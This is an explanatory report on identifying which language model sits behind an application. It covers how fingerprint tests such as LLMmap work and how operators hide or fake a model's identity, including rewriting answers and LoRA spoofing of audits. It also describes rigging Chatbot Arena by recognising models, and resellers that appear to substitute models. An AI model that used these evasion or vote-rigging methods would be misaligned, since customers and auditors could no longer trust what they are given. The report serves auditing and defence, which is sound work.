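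Outsiders would have struggled to detect Claude Fable 5's covert capability limits from its answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, a tester would have to send about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95 percent chance of triggering them at least once. Requests about building AI models would have triggered them sooner, but the tester would still have had to tell a deliberately weakened answer from normal variation in quality.

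Comparing with reference samples was not practical for most outsiders either. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards, but Anthropic gave access only to a few trusted partners.

Since an update on June 11, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has described the visible replacement, which passes flagged requests to an Opus model.

Visible switching can still mislead someone who tests a model's abilities without checking the labels. Mythos 5 scored far above the older Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Fable 5's classifiers passed the work to Opus 4.8. A tester trying to identify Fable 5 from its answers to such questions would partly be fingerprinting Opus 4.8.

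The rules also differ by subject and model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes some biology requests to Opus 5, but Opus 5 does not switch models for biology. Both models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, and no second model answers. If a request is refused and the developer has not set up a fallback, the developer receives status code 200 with a reason for stopping, so a tool that checks only the status code would count the refusal as a success.

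### Safeguards that leave no trace

All these methods depend on a safeguard that changes the reply, but some safeguards only record what happens. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that logs every decision and compares its active rules with "shadow" rules. Operators can test shadow rules without blocking anyone, so these rules could flag many requests without changing any answers.

Other safeguards act on an account rather than on a single request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI monitors use of its most capable cybersecurity models and suspends access only when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the developer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend one user after human review and warnings; otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. A tester who sends only a few requests would see normal answers and might wrongly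 conclude that nobody was monitoring the requests.

The same page shows that two customers can face different safeguards on the same model. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests and returns an error code for organisations whose data it does not retain. An outsider with one of these accounts would detect a safeguard that someone with an ordinary account might never see. Anthropic likewise considers "account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5, so results from one account may not apply to another.

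A blocking guardrail can also go unnoticed because nothing triggers it. Ten requests in a category will all pass about 6 percent of the time if the guardrail blocks one in four such requests, and about 60 percent of the time if it blocks one in twenty. The tester will also miss a guardrail for a subject they did not try. A model trained well enough to refuse every harmful request gives an output guardrail nothing to block, so that guardrail may stay hidden too.

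Finding no sign of a guardrail is therefore weak evidence that an application has none. Sending more requests can reduce uncertainty about guardrails that block requests or replies, but it cannot reveal monitoring that never affects a reply. It may also change which model the tester reaches. Vaughan describes how repeated flags in Codex could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, including harmless ones, so a tester who sent many suspicious requests could end up studying a weaker model than most customers use.

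## Hiding a model's identity and what it costs

The operator of an AI application can make its model harder to identify by withholding the most revealing answers, having a second model reword every answer, or spreading requests over several models. A provider that secretly serves a cheap model under an expensive model's name has a harder task, because its endpoint must also resemble the expensive model.

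### Changing the replies to revealing questions

An operator who knows LLMmap's eight questions could refuse to answer them, but a tester could reword them. Pasquini and colleagues therefore tried a defence that checks the model's answers instead of the user's questions, looking for mentions of the model or its maker and for typical refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". The questions that produce these answers were among the most useful for identification, and the answers are easy to recognise.

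The defence replaces any answer it flags, either with the fixed text "I cannot answer that" or with an answer from a model picked at random from the 42 in the study. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random version worked better because another model's answer adds false evidence, while the fixed text only removes evidence.

Testers can respond by asking different questions. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced both kinds of question and retrained LLMmap, its accuracy returned to roughly the original level. LLMmap also works with everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms, though it needs more of them than of its own questions. An operator could hardly block such requests without also blocking ordinary customers.

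Limiting the number of questions may not help much either. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to choose three questions from a pool of 50. LLMmap's method identified nine small open models in 94 percent of attempts with those questions, compared with 82 percent with three random ones.

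Replacing answers also makes the application less useful. If it runs one of Google's models, a filter that replaces answers containing the maker's name will also replace an answer about Google Maps. Replacing refusals with another model's answers could be dangerous, since a model with weaker safety training might provide the help that the original refused. Pasquini and colleagues warn that a defence covering every question that exposes a model's safety training could in effect cancel that training.

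### Rewriting every answer

Kurian and colleagues also tested a defence in which a second model rewords every answer to remove clues to its origin while keeping the meaning. They used the same nine open models, which have 1.5 to 10.7 billion parameters, and picked the second model at random from the other eight.

Without the defence, LLMmap identified eight of the models in all 20 attempts and the ninth in 18. The defence reduced accuracy to between 5 and 45 percent, depending on the model. Average accuracy also varied with the instructions given to the second model, from 24.4 to 47.4 percent across the seven versions that Kurian and colleagues tried.

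Even 24.4 percent is more than twice what a random choice among nine models would achieve, so the rewriting does not remove all evidence of the original model. In another 17.2 percent of attempts with the same instructions, LLMmap returned the name of the model that had done the rewriting. Repeated tests could still expose the original, a weakness Kurian and colleagues acknowledge. If LLMmap returned the right name 24 percent of the time and no other name more than 12 percent, 50 tests would on average produce the right name about 12 times and any other name at most six times.

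To compare the seven sets of instructions, they combined the cosine similarity between the original and rewritten answers with the share of attempts in which LLMmap failed:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − LLMmap's accuracy)

The best instructions had a similarity of 0.956, so their score was 0.5 × 0.956 + 0.5 × 0.756 = 0.856. Similarity ranged only from 0.944 to 0.968 across all seven, so the ranking depended almost entirely on LLMmap's accuracy.

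High similarity is weak evidence that a rewritten answer is still correct. If rewriting changed a product's return period from 30 days to 13, the answer's meaning vector would probably change very little. Kurian and colleagues also note that rewriting often loses the exact wording of the original. That may not matter in casual conversation, but it can in code, quotations or contracts.

LLMmap's training data contained no rewritten answers, so the fall in accuracy applies to a tester who does not expect rewriting. Rewriting probably gives much less protection against a tester who can collect and train on text rewritten in the same way. Sun and colleagues' retrained classifier still identified the model behind 91 percent of paraphrased replies, although the paraphrasing was not meant to hide the model's identity.

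Simpler changes of style hide even less. When Sun and colleagues asked four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, a classifier's accuracy at identifying them fell only from 96.3 to 93 percent. Asking for plain text reduced it to 91.4 percent. Changing the temperature probably does little too, because it has only a small detectable effect on the text. A classifier trained to tell which of five temperatures a model was using was right 37.9 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing.

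### AdaptPrint and ordinary filters

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint against safety and topic filters, which many applications have for other reasons. The off-topic filter flagged most of LLMmap's questions and 399 of the MMD test's 450, but few of AdaptPrint's. A filter that checked the applications' answers for harmful content flagged about 1 percent of the answers to AdaptPrint's questions. Most of those came from medical and fitness assistants and contained nothing explicitly harmful. AdaptPrint also remained effective at temperatures from 0 to 0.9.

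Li and colleagues did not test AdaptPrint against rewriting, which would probably affect it more. Half of its score depends on shared phrases, and rewording removes many of them. The continuation step might also favour the model that did the rewriting, because it starts from that model's text. A mix of models could also disrupt AdaptPrint, as a router can.

### Delay, expense and failed audits

Rewriting answers with a second model makes users wait longer. Suppose the first model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 400 tokens. Without rewriting, the user can start reading almost immediately and has the full answer after eight seconds. If the second model needs the complete answer before it starts, the user sees nothing for those eight seconds. If it then writes an answer of the same length at the same speed, the user has the full answer after 16 seconds.

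The operator pays to generate the answer twice, and also for the second model to read the first version. Kurian and colleagues suggest that a smaller, specialised model might be enough, but they did not test one. They tried using a third model to judge the rewriting, but it scored inconsistently, took considerably more time and added little to the similarity score.

Customers lose the ability to check what they bought. A test that compares an endpoint with reference samples will probably reject one that rewrites its answers, even if the named model wrote the originals. Much smaller changes can cause the same error. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, ran five open models with three different system prompts and left the weights unchanged. One prompt was a single space, another was the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and the third was a customer-service instruction of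 about 50 tokens. Every rejection in these 15 comparisons was therefore a false alarm:

| Test | False alarms |
|---|---|
| MMD test | 10 of 15 |
| Rank test | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap, adapted to compare two sources | 3 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 1 of 15 |

The single space alone made the MMD test reject three of the five models. Such hidden changes seem to be common. Wang and colleagues compared the token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the expected counts, and 44 percent of the endpoints deviated from the model's official template. Some had added a hidden system prompt.

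A tester can avoid these false alarms by accepting a wider range of settings, as *API-TAIL* does, but may then miss more real substitutions. An operator who keeps harmless settings secret therefore makes dishonest competitors harder to detect.

AgentProv reduces the conflict by identifying a model from the tools it picks rather than the text it writes. Many models can call tools, which are outside programs such as calendars or email services. Wang and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job and record which one it picks. Models differ in their choices, and a system prompt rarely changes them. With 20 such choices and 50 answers to each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models. An audit takes 1,000 queries and typically costs less than a dollar. An operator could therefore keep its system prompt private and still let customers check the model, if the customers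 can supply their own tools and have a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

### Passing for another model

Changing a model's behaviour in any way can help hide its identity, but passing it off as another model requires matching that model's behaviour wherever an auditor looks. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) got weaker models past representative fingerprint tests, though their success varied widely between tests and model families, and they used only small models.

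The same paper proves that a cheap disguise of this kind cannot be perfect. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Suppose a matrix W in the large model has rank k₁, and the corresponding matrix W′ in the small model has a lower rank, k₂. LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning, adds an update U of rank at most r. The rank of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the ranks:

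rank(W′ + U) ≤ k₂ + r

If k₂ + r is less than k₁, no update can make the two matrices equal, so they must give different outputs for some inputs.

For example, suppose the large model's matrix returns any input (x, y, z) unchanged, while the small model's matrix returns (x, 0, 0). Their ranks are 3 and 1. A rank-1 update can restore one missing number, so the small model's matrix returns (x, y, 0). The two matrices then give the same output for (2, 5, 0) but not for (2, 5, 1).

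An auditor could ask thousands of questions with z = 0 without finding a difference, while a single question with another value of z would reveal it. An auditor who examined only the first two numbers of each output would also miss it. Two further theorems in the paper show that, in general, an update that takes little compute can come close to the large model if the auditor's questions vary in only a few directions, and can escape a sufficiently simple check entirely. An auditor therefore gains more by varying the questions and examining the answers more closely than by asking more questions of the same kind.

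The proof covers only a single matrix and a low-rank update, so a provider that pays for full retraining might still produce a better imitation. A difference inside one layer also doesn't always change the model's text, so an auditor cannot use the theorem to work out how many questions are enough.

Even a successful disguise did not make the weaker models more capable. The disguised Gemma model solved about 9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the model it imitated solved 50 percent. The gap was much smaller for the Phi models, at 78 against 86 percent. A test of ability could expose the larger gap, unless the provider recognised the questions and treated them differently, one of the evasions Cai and colleagues considered.

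Wang and colleagues found a similar limit. A small Qwen model trained to imitate a larger one passed AgentProv on the questions from its training but failed on new ones. This evidence is modest because it covers only one pair of models and 12 new question templates. Instructing a model to imitate another failed in both cases they tried. Splitting requests between the real model and a substitute worked if the real model answered enough of them. AgentProv detected every mixture in which the real model answered 30 percent or less of the requests, and missed those in which it answered half. A provider that has to run the expensive model for half its traffic gives up about half of the saving from substitution.

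Zhang and colleagues argue that others can trust an audit only if its method is public, so they assume that a dishonest provider knows the method. An auditor can publish the method and still keep some of the questions private and replace them regularly, as Wang and colleagues recommend. But the provider in the 2026 spoofing study knew only what kind of questions to expect, not the exact questions, so auditors may need to vary the kind of question as well.

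### Why hiding an operating system is easier

The fingerprint scrubber of 2000 could hide an operating system with little disruption because it changed details that users rarely notice, such as the order of TCP options. Pasquini and colleagues point out that vendors could in theory standardise such details and end this kind of fingerprinting without losing any important function. But users choose a language model for its answers, so making all models answer alike would remove the reason to choose one over another. The researchers argue, but do not prove, that no practical defence is likely to both hide a model completely and keep it useful. The rewriting experiment suggests that an operator can still remove part of the fingerprint while keeping most of the meaning.

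Even in network security, specialists have advised against putting much effort into concealment. Fyodor (2003), who created Nmap, recommended in *Methods for evading Nmap OS Fingerprinting* that most companies instead work on patches, firewalls and removing unnecessary services, with an exception for some honeypots. Barroso Berrueta surveyed the available disguises in *A practical approach for defeating Nmap OS-Fingerprinting* and also ranked them below patches and firewalls.

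A disguise can create new weaknesses. Nmap's *Clever Trickery* describes a user who logged intrusion attempts with FakeBO, a program that made a computer look infected with the remote-control tool Back Orifice. An attacker used a security flaw in FakeBO to install a real back door. A rewriting model is also an extra component that can fail, and it reads text that strangers can influence. The Nmap guide adds that skilled attackers will probably see through a disguise, while worms and unskilled attackers rarely check what a machine is running before attacking it.

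## What attackers gain from knowing the model

If an operator can only partly hide its model, the risk depends on what an attacker could do with the model's name. Security researchers usually treat identification as reconnaissance, the gathering of information before an attack. Bhardwaj and Mishra call it one of the first steps when a security team tests an AI application by attacking it.

### The reconnaissance argument

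Knowing the model can help an attacker because models have different weaknesses. Pasquini and colleagues mention "glitch tokens", odd fragments of text that make particular models behave erratically, and a flaw that affects only one type of architecture. They also cite many studies in which inputs tailored to a specific model worked better than general ones.

An attacker who knows which model an application uses can prepare an attack without contacting the application. If the model is open, the attacker can download a copy and experiment on it. If it is closed, the attacker can buy access from the developer, which, according to Pasquini and colleagues, typically sets no limit on the number of prompts, while the application may have one. *ATLAS* (2026), the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes some kinds of preparation as "difficult to mitigate" because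 attackers can do them offline.

Identifying the model should therefore make attacks easier to develop and harder to notice. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 attempts to develop and the application allows 50 requests a day. An attacker who experiments on the application needs 20 days, and the operator has 1,000 chances to notice. An attacker who identifies the model with eight questions and develops the attack elsewhere sends the application only those questions and the finished attack.

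Knowing the model may help attackers less in practice. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of exposed model servers, notes that the leading AI companies have security teams, rate limits and systems for detecting abuse. Someone who prepares an attack on a closed model may escape the notice of the application's operator but not of the model's developer. An attack that works on the bare model may also fail against an application with its own system prompt and guardrails. Filters may flag the questions used to identify the model, as they did with most of LLMmap's.

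### Who is scanning, and for what

In January 2026, GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reported large-scale probing of honeypots that imitated servers running Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. Starting on December 28, 2025, two internet addresses tried more than 73 model endpoints and generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days. They tried model names from every major developer, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

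The messages were harmless. The most common was a greeting, followed by a simple question about US geography. About 18,000 of the messages also asked which model was answering. GreyNoise thinks the goal was probably to find out, without setting off alarms, which models responded. But a greeting or an easy factual question mostly shows that a server works and does little to tell models apart.

GreyNoise attributed the probes to a professional attacker who was "building target lists", because both addresses had a history of exploiting known software flaws, more than 200 in all. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article, went further and called the report the "first public confirmation" of such an actor. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, saw the same kind of probe in the logs of other honeypots but thought the senders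 were looking for open models "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

The number of requests doesn't show how widely attackers probe for AI models. GreyNoise believed that another campaign in the same data probably came from security researchers. A single scanner can also look like a trend, as in *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026), which traced weeks of probes for AI products to what appeared to be one address that had previously scanned ordinary ports.

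Evidence of what happens after such scans supports Stevens's interpretation. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal business in which bots find exposed AI servers, a second group of machines tests which models the servers offer and how well they respond, and a marketplace resells the access at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. The tests followed public scans by two to eight hours on average. Here the model's identity helps the thieves decide what the access is worth. One of GreyNoise's two addresses is in a block that Cohen and Fogel associate with this marketplace. However, neither report connects the two campaigns, and unrelated customers of the same hosting company could share that block.

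Scanners rarely need to fingerprint a model from its answers, because many servers list their models on request. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* recorded about 31,000 requests for such lists at its honeypots, but only 446 prompts asking a model to identify itself.

Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, gives the most detailed breakdown. Fourteen decoy servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks:

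| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Model lists, version checks and health checks | 76.5% |
| Searches for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% |
| Attacks on software the decoys did not run | 6.4% |
| Use of the model without permission | 5.8% |
| Attempts to bypass safety training or extract the system prompt | 1.8% |
| Searches for servers that connect models to tools | 1.4% |
| Tampering with models or settings | 0.7% |

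Knowing the model might help attackers bypass safety training or extract the system prompt, but such attempts came from only 32 addresses. Some visitors checked which model was really answering, apparently because people who steal access also worry about model substitution. They asked for the name behind the server's label, or posed riddles with numbers that changed each time so that a stored answer would fail.

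These figures come from security companies that sell protection against such traffic, and from honeypots, which are decoys that looked like unprotected servers. Someone planning a tailored attack on a bank's chatbot would have little reason to visit a honeypot. The honeypot data is therefore good evidence that people look for free access to models, but it provides little evidence of how often attackers identify the model behind a commercial application.

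### Exposure, harm and MITRE's rating

Surveys of exposed servers count potential targets, not attacks. SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third of them appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 10,600 public servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 percent of which required authentication. The totals differ partly because a count over ten months includes many servers that were online only briefly.

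Attackers can steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency and execute unauthorised commands on an exposed server without knowing which model it runs. The security company Wiz recorded all three on its honeypots, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them in further attacks. The model matters more in this case because a more capable one would presumably serve the agent better.

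MITRE's catalogue has an entry called "Discover AI Model Family", which covers both reading a system's documentation and analysing its answers. MITRE rates the technique "Feasible", the lowest of three levels. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. By contrast, MITRE rates the use of stolen accounts "Realized".

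The low rating is weak evidence that attackers don't identify models, because it depends on how people classify incidents. Cohen and Fogel list "Model family enumeration" among the activities in the criminal campaign they describe, but classify it under a different MITRE entry.

### Rigging a leaderboard

Recognising a model is enough to let an attacker manipulate a leaderboard that ranks anonymous models by votes. Chatbot Arena shows a user answers from two randomly chosen models and reveals their names only after the user votes for the better answer. Someone who recognises a model before voting can vote for it whenever it appears.

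Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how easily a voter could tell whether an answer came from a target model. They trained simple classifiers on word counts from the answers of 22 models. With the most suitable types of prompt, the classifiers were more than 95 percent accurate for most models. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because half the test answers came from the target.

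They then simulated rigged votes using records of about 1.7 million real ones, without touching the live leaderboard:

| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more interactions than votes because the target appears in only about one pair in 65. The target's rarity also makes the classifier's mistakes important. The simulation assumed that the classifier wrongly recognises the target 5 percent of the time, which would produce thousands of votes for the wrong models in 206,000 interactions. The published vote counts appear to leave these out, so an attacker would probably cast many more votes than the table shows.

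Without defences, the main expense is training the classifiers, which Huang and colleagues put at $440. They write the total cost of N actions as:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of training

Here m is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a limit of 100, an attacker who needs 206,000 interactions would need 2,060 accounts. The site could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then need a new prompt and a new classifier for every interaction, which would cost about $2.20 per interaction, or roughly $453,000 in total.

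Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024. The site already limited request rates, blocked bots, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when an answer mentioned a model's name. It worked with the researchers on further measures, including logins and reCAPTCHA tests, and said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The researchers concede that the defences cannot stop an attacker with enough money to hire many voters. Logins may also change how people vote, because they are no longer anonymous.

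The consequences could go beyond a company's reputation. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) considers an attacker who pushes a harmful model up a ranking so that more people download it.

### When an attacker doesn't need to identify the model

Many applications name their model in the interface, the documentation or a press release. If the name is accurate, fingerprinting adds little, though it can still reveal the exact version. It can also show that the name is wrong.

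Knowing the model helps an attacker most when the operator watches closely. Suppose three models run 60, 30 and 10 percent of applications, and an attacker has a reliable attack specific to each. Trying the attacks in order of the models' popularity takes 1.5 attempts on average, so knowing the model saves only half an attempt. But if the operator blocks anyone whose first attempt fails, knowing the model raises the attacker's chance of success from 60 to 100 percent.

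SentinelLABS found that among exposed Ollama servers, the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third by every measure, and 48 percent of servers used the same compressed format. It warns that one technique tuned to the most common setups could affect a large share of these servers. Commercial applications may be less uniform, because the owners of these servers tend to choose models that fit ordinary hardware. An attacker who correctly guesses the family still doesn't know the version.

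Some attacks work on models other than the one they were designed for. MITRE's entry on acquiring models accordingly includes models that are "representative" of the victim's. Pasquini and colleagues did not test these transferable attacks, so their work doesn't show how much an attacker who already has one would gain from identifying the model.

### Is concealment a defence or only a delay?

The best argument for concealment is that it forces attackers to work where the operator can see them. An attacker who cannot identify the model has to experiment on the application itself, under its rate limits and monitoring, or prepare for several models at once. Many attackers will not bother to do either. Cohen and Fogel write that the criminals they studied look for the path of least resistance, and that a public AI service can deter them with rate limits and usage caps. By the same logic, hiding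 the model may deter attackers even if they could eventually identify it, as long as other targets are less trouble.

Hiding which model an application uses does not fix the model's weaknesses. A well-resourced attacker can probably still identify the model, and one success is enough because the attacker can share the result. An operator can replace a leaked password in minutes, but replacing a model may mean retesting the whole product, and the attacker can then identify the new model in the same way. If identification takes a week and the operator changes models every two months, the model's identity is hidden for about an eighth of the time.

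How often an attacker has to identify the model probably matters more than how hard it is each time. On a leaderboard, the attacker must identify the model again for every vote, so a little extra effort each time adds up over hundreds of thousands of interactions. An application usually keeps its model for weeks or months, so an attacker can identify it once and reuse the result. Concealment can therefore protect a leaderboard, but for most applications it mainly delays the attacker, which helps only if the operator uses that time to detect the attacker or fix the weakness.

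Hiding the model's name would do little to protect the exposed servers that scanners look for, since a thief can test a model's capabilities without knowing its name. Cohen and Fogel's first recommendation is to require authentication on every model endpoint, which they say eliminates opportunistic attacks of the kind they observed.

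## What audits of commercial services have found

Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit covered open Llama models, which they could run themselves. In March 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security published *Real Money, Fake Models*, which they later revised. It mainly examines closed models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, sold through unofficial resellers. These "shadow APIs", as the paper calls them, don't document where they send requests. The term excludes gateways that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter. Customers turn to resellers because official access is expensive or unavailable where they live. OpenAI, for instance, does not offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran.

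### Resellers in published research

The CISPA researchers began with papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model over the internet, and 21 of those used an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the resellers' internet addresses, which brought the total to 17 resellers and 187 papers. Of these papers, 116 had passed peer review at a conference or journal.

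Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the revised version appeared, so nobody can now check which models those services supplied to the researchers who relied on them.

The audit covered three popular resellers, labeled A, E and H in the paper, so its findings about model identity do not extend to the other 14. The researchers tested eight models at each, 24 endpoints in all, and compared them with the official services between September and December 2025. They did not contact the resellers, because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved, so the paper includes no explanation from them.

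### What the fingerprints matched

The researchers updated LLMmap's list of models and ran it on every endpoint. At 11 of the 24 (45.83 percent), the closest match was not the model named:

| Model sold | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |
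| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Another three endpoints matched the right model, but their distance from the stored fingerprint was more than 1.25 times that of the official service.

The paper separates three claims that a failed test might seem to support. *Divergence* means that an endpoint does not behave like the official one, whatever the cause. The researchers report evidence of *substitution* only when the fingerprint matches a particular other model, and they note that such a match is not proof. In a *deceptive model claim*, a reseller sells an endpoint under one model's name, but its fingerprint matches another model. Despite the word "deceptive", the paper says this does not establish the operator's intent.

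The evidence for substitution is much stronger for some of the 11 endpoints than for others. DeepSeek-Reasoner, unlike DeepSeek-Chat, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reseller A's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat and scored 38.89 percentage points below the official service on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. These two independent kinds of evidence suggest that the customer was not getting the reasoning model.

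The evidence that resellers A and E sold GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 is less convincing. Their accuracy on the same mathematics problems was only 2.22 to 7.78 points below official GPT-5's, or two to seven more wrong answers out of 90 over three runs of 30 problems. The researchers acknowledge that a 9-billion-parameter model should have done far worse, and suggest that a substitute can sometimes perform nearly as well on standard tests. A simpler explanation is that LLMmap misidentified the model. The two endpoints were 59 and 79 percent further from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint than official GPT-5 was from its own, which could happen if the true model was missing from LLMmap's list or a hidden system prompt had changed the answers.

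In four other cases, the match was a larger or newer model from the same company. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to serve GPT-5 to customers who ordered GPT-5 mini. LLMmap may have misidentified GPT-5 mini as GPT-5, or the reseller may have served one model under several product names. Misidentification is less likely for the Gemini endpoints, because LLMmap usually distinguished Gemini 2.0 Flash from 2.5 Flash in a later check with known models.

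The researchers also ran the MMD test, using questions from four benchmarks. It found a difference from the official endpoint in 40 of 66 comparisons. If every endpoint behaved like the official one, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three. This is good evidence that endpoints diverged from the official one, but it is weaker evidence of model substitution because the test also reacts to hidden prompts and changed settings.

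Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell, though with so few endpoints the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship. Reseller A charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the official rate for GPT-5, yet both endpoints failed the fingerprint test.

### The right fingerprint with the wrong answers

The largest loss of accuracy occurred on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the LLMmap fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers. Through Google's official service, the model correctly answered 83.82 percent of the questions in MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. Through the resellers, it averaged 36.95 percent on MedQA and scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official service on a test of legal reasoning.

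The researchers suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. They also mention shortened inputs and hidden changes to the prompt as possible causes. The three resellers' scores fell by almost the same amount, between 46.51 and 47.21 points, so a shared cause seems likely. For example, they might have bought access from the same supplier, but the scores are not enough to confirm this.

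The MMD test can also miss a large loss of quality. Reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official model on the mathematics problems but passed both the fingerprint test and the MMD test on those problems. A customer who cares about answer quality therefore has to measure it directly.

The resellers' endpoints gave more harmful answers than the official ones in some comparisons and less harmful answers in others. The researchers sent each endpoint harmful requests, using several known methods of getting around safety training, and had another model score the answers, with higher scores for more harmful ones. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. In another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through reseller A.

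The second difference matters less than the first because it is a doubling of a very small number. A safety researcher who tested Gemini through one of these resellers would have concluded that it resisted the attack considerably better than it did. Publishing that result under Gemini's name would mislead people who use the official service.

### How much a failed test proves

To estimate how often their tests were wrong, the researchers built six endpoints. Three served the advertised model and three served a different one, following patterns from the audit. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model in 3 percent of its decisions and missed substitutions in 5 percent. The corresponding rates for the MMD test were 4.67 percent and 18.67 percent.

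Even with these low error rates, many flags are false when substitution is rare. Let p be the share of endpoints that substitute, w the test's power and f its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is:

share right = p w / (p w + (1 − p) f)

LLMmap detects 95 percent of model substitutions and wrongly flags 3 percent of honest endpoints. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served a different model from the one they advertised, it would correctly flag 47.5 of them on average. It would also flag 28.5 of the 950 honest endpoints, so 37.5 percent of the 76 flagged endpoints would be falsely accused.

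A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table applies four rules to the same 1,000 endpoints:

| An endpoint fails if | Substituting endpoints that fail | Honest endpoints that fail | Share of failures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap flags it once | 47.5 of 50 | 28.5 of 950 | 62.5% |
| LLMmap flags it twice in a row | 45.1 | 0.9 | 98% |
| LLMmap and the MMD test both flag it | 38.6 | 1.3 | 97% |
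| Either LLMmap or the MMD test flags it | 49.5 | 71.5 | 41% |

The number of failed checks that should count against an endpoint depends on how the result will be used. The CISPA researchers advise other scientists to avoid an endpoint that fails any one check. This is sensible for someone choosing a service for an experiment, since wrongly rejecting an endpoint that runs the advertised model does little harm. Someone who wants to accuse a provider in public needs two failures, although this stricter rule misses more substitutions.

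Repeating a test does not always produce independent results, because a hidden system prompt affects every run. Chance differences between answers usually disappear in a second run. If such lasting causes explained all 28.5 false alarms, those endpoints would also fail the second test, and only about 61 percent of the endpoints that failed twice would be correctly flagged. Switching from LLMmap to the MMD test doesn't solve the problem, because a hidden prompt can make an endpoint fail both.

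The 3 percent figure may also be too low for real services, because it comes from three honest endpoints that the researchers set up themselves. When Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompts of 15 honest endpoints, an adapted version of LLMmap wrongly flagged three of them. If the false-alarm rate were really 20 percent, 190 of the 950 honest endpoints would be flagged, and only one flag in five would be correct.

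False alarms cannot explain most of the failures in the CISPA audit, however. If all 24 endpoints had served the advertised models, a 3 percent false-alarm rate would have produced fewer than one failure on average, and a 20 percent rate about five, but 11 endpoints failed. With the 3 percent rate, the best estimate is that about 11 endpoints were substituting models. With the 20 percent rate, it is about eight, and about three of the failures would be false alarms. Both estimates are rough because the endpoints belong to only three resellers, and one reseller's practices can affect all eight of its endpoints.

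### Did Kimi and DeepSeek answer with Claude?

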